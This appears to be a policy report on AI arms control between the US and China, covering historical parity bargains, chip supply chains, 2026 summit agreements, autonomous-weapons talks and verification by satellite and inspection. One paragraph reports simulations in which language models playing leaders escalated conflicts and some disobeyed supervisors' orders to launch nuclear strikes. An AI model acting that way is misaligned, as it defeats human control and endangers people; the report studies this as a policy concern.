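Japan's acceptance of the lower naval ratio in 1922 supports Mahmood. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy, and the navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, doubted that it could outbuild the much richer United States. American codebreakers were also reading Japanese telegrams, so Hughes knew that the delegates had permission to settle for 60 percent. Britain is a partial counter-example. It had been the leading naval power for more than a century, but it accepted equality with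 the United States because the Americans could overtake it if they chose.

The history of the INF Treaty is similar. In 1981 the United States offered to cancel its planned medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped the ones it already had. The Soviet Union refused, and agreed to eliminate them only after the American missiles had arrived. By then its lead was shrinking, but it still gave up more than the United States, destroying 1,846 missiles to the Americans' 846.

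Mahmood's claim covers only agreements between two states, so it leaves out the most unequal arms agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and required every other member to do without them, in return for a promise of help with civilian nuclear power. Many of those other members did not want a bomb or relied on an ally's. India, Pakistan and Israel, which did want a bomb, stayed out.

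The parity argument is hard to refute with evidence, because whenever a weak state signs, someone can say that it expected to become weaker. Refusals are more informative. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority and giving up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and tested one of its own three years later. It also rejected the missile freeze proposed in 1964, when it was again far behind.

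China has taken the same position on nuclear weapons. In April 2026, a Chinese government report quoted in Amuse on X's *China Will Soon Have 1,000 Nuclear Missiles* rejected three-way disarmament talks, saying China's force was "nowhere near" those of the United States and Russia. An outside estimate put it at roughly 620 warheads. The first Trump administration also failed to get China into such talks, according to CISAC's *What comes after New START?*. Gottemoeller (2025), who negotiated New START for the United States, told the Senate that new talks should "control a Chinese rush to parity". That would mean reaching a deal before China catches up, which China has so far declined to do. At Shenzhen in November 2026, it did agree to a dialogue with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear risks, but without ceilings or inspections.

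These cases suggest that the size of the gap matters less than whether the weaker state thinks it can catch up. Stalin thought the Soviet Union could, but Kato Tomosaburo did not think Japan could.

### The American lead in AI

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones differ widely. McGuire, who ran policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, puts the gap at eight months in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written in spring 2026. Mahmood estimates six to twelve months. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief from that April, puts it at two to three. Trump said in September that the United States led by at least a year and that some people thought two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The size of the gap depends partly on whether one counts models that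 companies hold back from release, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

The gap in chips is wider. McGuire expected China to produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and Mahmood says about 4 percent. China uses much more computing power than it produces, because its companies also buy, rent and smuggle American chips. The research group Epoch AI found that in early 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 percent. In November 2026 a House of Representatives committee said the US government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters report listed by the Council on Foreign Relations.

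McGuire wants the United States to widen its AI lead over China before negotiating. He argues that China won't accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up, and that tighter export controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. He expects that China would then see even modest restraints on American AI as a gain, and would be more likely to comply because it would expect superior American models to detect cheating. McGuire says that AI doubles in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead means four times the capability, and a 24-month lead means 64 times. These figures are loose because "capability" has no agreed unit, but they show why he expects a longer lead to change China's position.

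This plan also needs the leading country to sign, and it may not want to. Asked in September about sharing technology with China, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He also ruled out "putting on brakes". The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that he didn't think there would be talks if China were ahead. By the same reasoning, a United States two years ahead might have little reason to accept a limit.

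A simple calculation shows both effects. Suppose each side gets 1 for winning the AI race, 0 for losing it, and −1 if the race ends in disaster. Let r be the chance of disaster and p the leader's chance of winning if there is none. Racing is then worth (1 − r)p − r to the leader and (1 − r)(1 − p) − r to the follower. A limit would divide the prize without a race, and each side would sign only if its share were worth at least as much as racing.

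| Leader's chance of winning (p) | Chance of disaster (r) | Smallest share the leader accepts | Smallest share the follower accepts | Would equal shares work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.26 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.08 | No, the leader refuses |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0 | Yes |

A wider lead makes the follower willing to accept less, as McGuire expects, but it also makes the leader demand more. Some bargain would still suit both sides, perhaps a higher ceiling on training for the United States than for China, like the naval ratios. Equal terms become possible again if both governments come to think the race is dangerous enough, however far ahead one of them is. The calculation leaves out cheating and assumes that the two governments agree about the odds, which they may not.

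McGuire considers the possibility that a frightening event would change Beijing's priorities, as the Cuban missile crisis did for Washington and Moscow, but he thinks it reckless to wait for one. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the great powers have shown so little interest in arms control partly because no such shock has occurred, and partly because a government that seems eager for a deal invites its rival to demand concessions elsewhere.

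Export controls may also undermine the lead they are supposed to protect. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) say that more restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Trump has made the same point about selling chips: "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." China would be harder to limit later if it had its own chip industry. But the controls will probably slow China down for the next few years, because it produces so few advanced chips.

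Chip controls could also serve as leverage if Washington offered to relax them in return for limits on Chinese AI. Chinese officials wanted to discuss relaxing them at talks in Geneva in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the United States should reject any such trade of "chips for safety", and McGuire wants the controls kept out of the talks altogether. Under either position, however, China would get no relief from the controls by agreeing to a limit.

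Some limits would hardly affect the race. Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants terrorists to make a biological weapon with an AI model, whichever country trained it. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes that the two countries start there. In the Indian Express article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, Bharath Reddy of India's Takshashila Institution suggests controlling who can use the most dangerous models, for instance by requiring companies to check customers' identities. The parity argument has little force against agreements of this kind because they would leave both countries free to train whatever they liked.

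### The countries that make and host the chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. It prints them with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply, and much of the fast memory the chips need comes from South Korea. Unlike the countries that joined the landmine ban, these smaller countries control something the great powers can't do without.

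Taiwan and the Netherlands are more likely to help enforce a bargain between Washington and Beijing than to force one on them. They could in theory impose their own limit by refusing to supply anyone who exceeded it. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence, and the chipmaking machines sold by the Dutch company ASML contain American parts, which gives Washington a say in where they go. The Netherlands already restricts sales to China at American urging.

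Countries that host data centres also matter, because if a treaty counted only the chips on American and Chinese soil, either side could train its largest models in Malaysia or the Persian Gulf, as Germany trained pilots in the Soviet Union in the 1920s. The loopholes McGuire wants to close already include renting chips remotely and smuggling them through third countries. In November 2026 the Trump administration blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American authorities were investigating for possible chip diversion.

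That same month Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he carried this out, there would be fewer places to monitor. A limit could also assign training to the company's home country rather than the data centre's location, so that a Chinese firm's training in Malaysia counted against China's total. Inspectors would then need Malaysia's permission as well as China's.

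Many of these countries would have mixed feelings about a limit written by two rich powers. In July 2026, China launched an organisation for AI cooperation whose 29 member countries include no major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed a similar complaint by offering access to civilian nuclear technology. An AI treaty might also have to offer access to models or computing power.

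### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese leaders first discussed the dangers of AI at length in Woodside, California, in 2023, and talks in Geneva followed in 2024. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese tend to regard American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Even this took more than a year to negotiate, according to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, partly because Russia had opposed similar language. The statement is a limit of sorts, though neither government was known to want AI to control that decision.

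The two governments returned to the subject after Anthropic revealed Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed both. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the governments agreed to hold an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) describes each in one sentence. The White House text, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is nearly the same.

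These are agreements to talk, which War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. It notes that they restrain neither country's AI. A warning could still matter if, say, an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and Beijing took it for an attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents. Those rules would also help with a later limit, because a government can't declare company activity that it hasn't been told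 about.

Bessent added in November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they reached their understanding on military decisions and also agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. Trump told reporters the next day that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us." Nobody has said what the guardrails would forbid or when the two governments would negotiate them, so they limit nothing yet. They are still a change for Trump, who had said in September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

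China did not agree to the new US restrictions on chips. According to BigGo Finance, the United States tightened its controls on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the United States would restrict such sales, in remarks quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), and Trump said he wanted China to have only "older chips". The restrictions limit what China can buy, but they don't limit what either country may train with the chips it has.

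Beijing shows signs of growing more worried about AI. In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay on global AI governance. It described advanced models as already beginning to escape human control and warned that runaway progress could endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment knew of no stronger warning in such an authoritative Chinese publication. If the leadership shares this view, a deal on equal terms becomes easier to imagine. But the essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and Chinese officials have been talking about human control of AI while pressing for looser chip controls.

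Britain has proposed bringing in more countries. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always stay in control of AI. He hopes to conclude this "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Independent checks would go beyond anything the United States and China have accepted from each other, but the proposal would not limit training. The G20 includes the United States, China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands. It works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the compact or weaken it until it required nothing new.

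## Limits on AI weapons

Britain's proposed compact rests on human control of AI, which is hard to observe in a weapon. The same drone can attack without approval or wait for an operator to approve a strike, depending on its software mode. The airframe, sensors and explosive are identical in both modes, and a soldier may be able to switch modes in minutes by changing a setting or installing an update. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, make the same point about military AI in general: foreigners may be able to see a vehicle's sensors but not the algorithm that uses them.

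### Detection chance and breakout time

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal without inspectors depends on how likely the watcher is to detect cheating and how soon the cheat would succeed. A hidden software mode is bad for the deal in both respects. Satellites can't photograph it, so the detection chance τ is close to zero. Installing it takes minutes, so breakout time is very short and λ, the chance of success within one period, is close to 1. An attempt also costs almost nothing. With λ = 1 and k = 0, the condition for a closed deal shrinks to

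S ≥ W − V

The deal must therefore save a side at least as much as it would gain by cheating. In the earlier illustration, the deal saved 2 and cheating gained 8, so the deal would fail. The chance of detection no longer matters, because the cheater finishes before anyone could catch it. A deal could still hold if removing the person brought little advantage, but not otherwise.

This exaggerates how fast a whole army could change. Someone has to write the software, train it on pictures of enemy vehicles, test it and teach troops when to rely on it, which can take years. But a limit on use alone would let armies do all of that legally. They would also have a legitimate reason to do it, since software that recognises a tank also helps a drone keep following one that an operator has chosen. The model's assumption that a successful cheat reveals its new weapon to bargain with it is too optimistic,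 because an army could keep the software in reserve until a war began.

A military may gain a large advantage by letting drones strike without human approval. An operator who approves each strike usually needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. A drone that doesn't need approval can attack despite jamming, and one soldier can launch many of them. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, Ukrainian operators increasingly assign tasks to groups of drones instead of piloting each one, although manufacturers expect a person to keep deciding whether to strike.

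### What made earlier weapons limits work

Lamberth and Scharre studied weapons limits since the nineteenth century to learn what made states want them and what made them workable. They argue that governments weigh a weapon's military value against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising they think it is, and that military value usually counts for more. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet most governments have renounced chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament has not been achieved.

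States also hold back because they expect an enemy to respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre call this reciprocity and cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

Whether a limit works depends on how clear it is, whether armed forces are able to obey it, whether others can check that they do, and how many states it needs. Total bans have done better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Armed forces can also break a limit by accident. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany for a time avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. A limit's legal status seems to make little difference to whether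 it works. During the Cold War the superpowers showed some restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement.

Lamberth and Scharre call the ability to verify essential to an agreement's long-term success. Yet the successes they list include the landmine and cluster-munition bans, which have no inspectors, and a 1995 ban on lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. An observer can't tell from a laser's power what it was designed to do. The laser ban has held so far, probably because armies gain little from blinding soldiers they could shoot. Verification seems to matter most when the weapon is valuable, but value is easier to judge in hindsight, because weapons that armies have given up tend to look useless.

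### Three possible limits

Lamberth and Scharre do not score particular proposals, but their factors give quite different results for three limits that governments and campaigners have discussed.

| Factor | No autonomous weapons that target people | A person approves each attack | A person decides on nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value of the forbidden thing | High against infantry | High where jamming or speed makes approval costly | Low |
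| Perceived horror | High | Varies with the target | Very high |
| Reciprocity | Works if the victim can identify a breach | The same, but breaches are harder to identify | Weak, since copying a breach brings little benefit |
| Clarity | Fair | Poor | Good for the launch order, poor for AI advice before it |
| Ability to obey | Software may mistake people for objects | Radio links fail | High |
| Checking from outside | Poor | Very poor | Almost none |
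| States needed | Many | Many | Nine |

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), campaigners and many governments want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) describes. Such a ban would still let armies use autonomous weapons against missiles or tanks. The Ottawa Convention already bans anti-personnel mines, which are in effect crude autonomous weapons, but the recent withdrawals from it show how such a ban can weaken when its members feel threatened.

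The line between targeting vehicles and targeting people is also blurred. A drone that attacks trucks kills the people inside them, and the same recognition software can learn to find soldiers. Many states and some armed groups can get cheap drones. The UN human rights office has warned that criminal organisations could get autonomous weapons that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

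A rule requiring a person to approve each attack would cover more weapons, but it would need exceptions. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has been able to fire automatically at incoming missiles since 1980, because a sailor may not have time to react. The rule would also have to define approval. If one operator supervises twenty drones and each proposes a target every minute, the operator has an average of three seconds to judge each one. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestions, especially when they are tired or hurried. When the radio link fails, the drone must abandon the attack or break the rule, so jamming would make the rule hardest to keep in the middle of a battle.

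Armies would give up much less under a rule that a person must decide on nuclear use. Leaders want to keep this decision for themselves, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. The best military reason for automating it is that a surprise attack could kill the leaders before they order retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that case, but it left the final launch to a small crew in a bunker, even though no treaty required it to.

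*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which language models played national leaders. In one experiment, all five models escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. In another, with twelve newer models, some disobeyed their supervisors' orders and launched nuclear strikes. These were games with models older than today's, but they suggest another reason to be cautious about automated launch.

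A nuclear rule could therefore hold even though, as Lamberth and Scharre note, an adversary probably couldn't observe a breach. The rule wouldn't restrict the advice AI gives to the person who decides. An AI system might interpret the radar data and recommend a launch to a president with ten minutes to decide. The president would still make the decision, but might have no independent way to judge the warning.

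### The Shenzhen understanding

The fullest account of what Trump and Xi agreed about weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 comes from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He ruled out letting SI be "autonomous for major military actions" and said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

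Those phrases describe different rules. A rule about "any military decisions" would cover a drone's choice of a single truck, but a rule about "major military actions" probably would not. A general could satisfy a rule about launching operations by ordering an offensive in which thousands of drones picked their own targets.

The Chinese account is vaguer. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff, Xi told Trump that the two countries should cooperate to reduce the security risks of AI and keep it "under human control". This proposal concerns AI in general and doesn't mention military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement contained the agreement, so nobody can settle the difference by consulting a text.

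Udinmwen notes that the two governments have yet to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. "Involved" could mean approving each target, setting a mission days earlier, or only being able to call it off. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies. He fears that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The machine would then effectively make decisions in which a person was still formally involved.

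Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with the competition over AI, in which the United States "must stay ahead". The understanding does not seem to have changed either side's military plans. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Congress could give the American promise some substance by passing the two bills on human judgement in warfare that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, but it has not done so.

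The statement that Biden and Xi made in November 2024 on human control of nuclear use was narrower and firmer, because it covered one identifiable decision and "control" is a stronger word than "involved". The White House published it, and China's summary of the meeting repeated the point, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*. The two leaders also called for caution in developing military AI, but didn't name anything that either country would refrain from building.

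Neither the 2024 statement nor the Shenzhen understanding included a way to check compliance. This omission matters less for nuclear weapons, because neither leader has much reason to cheat. If Bessent's broadest wording is accurate, Trump and Xi extended the promise to every military decision, including those where removing the person could win a battle.

### The UN talks

In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, diplomats in Geneva were arguing about whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. They were attending the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block a proposal. According to Human Rights Watch, by 2025 India, Israel, Russia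 and the United States had repeatedly used this rule to stop proposals to negotiate a binding treaty.

A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible contents for an agreement and adopted them by consensus early on 5 September 2026. RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft in Geneva and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version also no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons, or to their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability means being able to reconstruct how a system came to attack a particular target. A working paper by the ICRC (2026) shows that the draft discussed that summer still required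 traceability.

The experts did keep a statement that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. Russia told a preparatory meeting that each state should decide what form this control takes, according to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

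Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) brought a proposal to the November conference to start negotiating rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty. But Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the parties agreed on 21 November only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the accord should be legally binding.

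Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Diplomats told *The Guardian*, as relayed by RBC-Ukraine, that Russia was deliberately stalling but that the United States had looked for a statement everyone could accept. The United States told the conference about the Shenzhen discussion of human control but still declined a binding treaty. South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement. China, Ukraine and Iran were among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one. China risked little by taking this position, since Russia and the United States were sure to refuse.

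The opponents are a small minority in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against and 15 states abstaining. According to Anews, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, in October 2026. Such resolutions don't oblige any state to stop using a weapon. They could lead to a treaty negotiated outside the consensus rule, as the landmine ban was, but the same important states would probably not join.

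### What the experts' draft would check

*Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had reached by December 2025, does not provide for declarations, inspections or outside investigators. Each state would review the legality of its own weapons and could choose to tell others about its methods, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Each would also investigate its own incidents.

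The September version does not seem to have added outside checks. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told the preparatory meeting that it covered responsibility and accountability, but mentioned no way for states to check one another. Türkiye put on record its understanding that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data, or to keep a person in constant direct control.

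Some provisions of the 2025 draft would be easier to observe than approval of each strike. It called on states to limit the area, duration and number of attacks in an autonomous mission, to ensure the weapons could be switched off, and to confine them to military objects. If drones kept striking for days across a whole province, outsiders would have reason to doubt that anyone had set such limits.

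Whether a weapon meets the experts' definition depends heavily on facts that outsiders can't see. According to a UN transcript of their last session, the chair explained that the definition covers whatever a system "is capable of", regardless of its designer's purpose. That would spare inspectors the arguments about intentions that have plagued the Biological Weapons Convention. But the definition also distinguishes between a specific group of targets that soldiers have picked out and a category within which the system chooses. Even if two drones destroy the same tanks, one sent to find and destroy "tanks" counts as autonomous, while one sent against a formation that soldiers had already identified apparently does not.

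### Ways of checking human control

Nuclear inspectors can often measure something physical. Under the INF Treaty, for example, they could use neutron detectors and an X-ray scanner to tell SS-20s from SS-25s. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI systems have nothing equivalent to measure. Researchers can partly trace how a model reaches its outputs, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

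Inspectors could still learn a lot from a drone if its owner let them open it. They could copy the software, run it on test images and see whether it attacked without a command. They would also learn what the drone recognises and how to fool it, so few armies would agree to the inspection. Lamberth and Scharre hope that future methods will confirm how software behaves without revealing anything else about it, but they worry most that a state could update the software after the inspectors left.

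Random sampling can catch a cheating army only if it installs the forbidden software before the inspection. If 1 percent of a large fleet carries the software, inspectors who check 100 drones at random have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that does, and checking 300 raises this to 95 percent. If the army keeps the software on a server until the day it plans to use it, inspectors have no chance of finding it on the drones, however many they check.

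One answer is to monitor the software continuously. A device on each weapon could compute a digital fingerprint, a short number that changes whenever anyone alters the program, and report any change. Inspectors would then know whether the software was still the version they had examined. But few commanders would want a foreign transmitter on their weapons. Armies also update software for innocent reasons, and Lamberth and Scharre warn that a reported change just before a conflict could make other states think the army was breaking the agreement.

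Another answer is to build the approval step into hardware, for instance by storing the firing program in memory that nobody can rewrite. An army could still replace the chips, but it would have to do this one weapon at a time, which might take weeks and leave physical traces. Breakout would then be slow enough to give monitors a chance to detect it. Inspectors would need to confirm that the chip controlled the warhead and that no second circuit bypassed it.

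States could also limit things that anyone can see. To prevent swarms of small drones from hunting people, Lamberth and Scharre suggest banning all small armed drones, whatever their software can do. A photograph of a small armed drone in service would then prove a breach. Cold War negotiators similarly limited whole classes of missile because they couldn't easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. But armies would also have to give up piloted drones, which Ukraine and Russia now rely on every day, and a civilian drone can carry a grenade. Armies would give up less under limits on range, endurance or payload, but those limits would only reduce the damage an autonomous weapon could do.

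Rules about behaviour are partly verifiable. Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement on how autonomous ships should act near other vessels, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies to avoid incidents at sea. Another crew could see whether an autonomous ship kept its distance, whatever software it ran, but couldn't tell how it would behave after the next update.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a record of each attack, including what the operator saw and did, and lodge its digital fingerprint with a treaty body. Investigators could later request the record and use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it since. The record could prove that someone pressed a button at a certain time, but not that the person had looked carefully. Inspectors would also have to trust the recording equipment to rule out the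 state having falsified the record before taking the fingerprint.

### Would war reveal a breach?

There is a reasonable argument that a limit on use needs no verification in peacetime. Other countries learned that Germany had used chlorine at Ypres without inspecting its factories. If a state breaks a promise not to use a weapon in a certain way, its enemies will find out, and the fear that they will respond in kind may be enough to restrain it. On this view, governments should agree on a rule now and avoid years of argument about access to source code.

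An autonomous strike is harder to recognise than a gas attack because it can leave the same crater as a strike that a person approved. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how much a person was involved in an attack. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had pursued retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that their users had programmed them to attack without a data link to the operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had chosen its own target, and the manufacturer said an operator had to press a button first.

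Captured weapons can provide better evidence. If a drone has no receiver, an operator can't approve its target after launch, and investigators may find target-recognition software in its memory. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that carried an Nvidia processor and could reportedly select targets by itself. Finds like this show what a weapon can do, but rarely whether someone had approved a particular target before launch or before jamming cut the link. An exploded drone may also leave little to examine.

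A large number of attacks could reveal a practice that no single attack could. If an army struck hundreds of targets in a minute with only a few dozen operators, its claim that someone had considered each one would be hard to believe. Defectors, intercepted orders and captured manuals could add to the evidence. Intelligence services would see this evidence before the public did, and both sides in a war have reasons to lie about it.

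Uncertainty also interferes with retaliation in kind. An army that wrongly believes its enemy has dropped human approval may drop it too, and an army that wants to drop it can accuse its enemy first as an excuse. A falsely accused government would want evidence that a person had approved the strike. The traceability requirement that the experts deleted in September would have pushed states to build weapons that could supply this evidence. Without that requirement, even an army that obeyed the rule might have no record of the approval.

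## What can be seen of AI training from outside

Training a frontier model takes a huge building full of chips, with an electrical substation beside it and rows of cooling fans outdoors, all of which a satellite can photograph. Only a few companies can afford such a building. In these respects a frontier data centre resembles a battleship of the 1920s, which rival navies could count without inspectors. A soldier, by contrast, can switch a drone to an autonomous mode without changing anything a satellite could photograph.

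### The size of a forbidden run

Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁷ operations. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and the compute used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs of late 2026 would exceed the limit.

A developer that wanted to finish such a run in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, could use Nvidia's H100, the chip that researchers treat as a standard unit. In training, an H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

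4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations per chip

10²⁷ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 320,000 chips

Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network, so the run needs about 450 megawatts, nearly half of Seattle's average electricity consumption. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold, needs about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts.

The results differ for other chips. Epoch AI measures data centres in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would match a data centre's peak performance. The table uses its estimates for two sites, from *Huawei Horinger* and *Google Omaha*.

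| Hardware | H100-equivalents per megawatt | Power for 10²⁷ in 90 days | Power for 10²⁵ in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 710 | 450 MW | 4.5 MW |
| Huawei chips at Horinger, 2026 | 480 | 670 MW | 6.7 MW |
| Google chips at Omaha, 2026 | 840 | 380 MW | 3.8 MW |
| Google chips at Omaha, 2028 (projected) | 2,290 | 140 MW | 1.4 MW |

These figures cautiously assume that chips deliver about a fifth of their peak speed. The MIRI draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), assumes half in its estimate of the cost of training. Using that assumption here would cut every power figure by 60 percent. A developer willing to wait could also use fewer chips. About 79,000 H100s would finish the larger run in a year.

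### Buildings and cooling

Analysts who search satellite images for AI data centres look for cooling units, rows of diesel backup generators and a substation close to one large building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate a site's power from such images. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size and number of the fans indicate how much power the building can use. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from these, and a permit listing the flow of cooling water implied almost exactly the same figure. Epoch AI thinks about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site it estimated at 450 megawatts would probably have between 320 and 630.

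Estimates made from outside can be wrong. Epoch AI once estimated the power of a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for its size, because it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another.

Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power is harder. At Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI followed Huawei's site from the first land clearing in October 2023. It judged that one building was operating by August 2026, partly because turning fans had left coloured smears in the image. It estimated the whole site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, but the computing estimate also depends on which chips are inside and on a reported figure for how many of the racks are full. With the mix of chips that Google is expected to have in Omaha in 2028, 170 megawatts would support nearly 390,000 H100-equivalents, and the building could look the same from outside.

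Satellite images are especially useful for checking announcements about construction. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares this with an image taken 18 days earlier, in which even the foundations were unfinished. According to the same study, ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to locating unknown data centres or monitoring a data centre's activity after it opens, when little changes outdoors.

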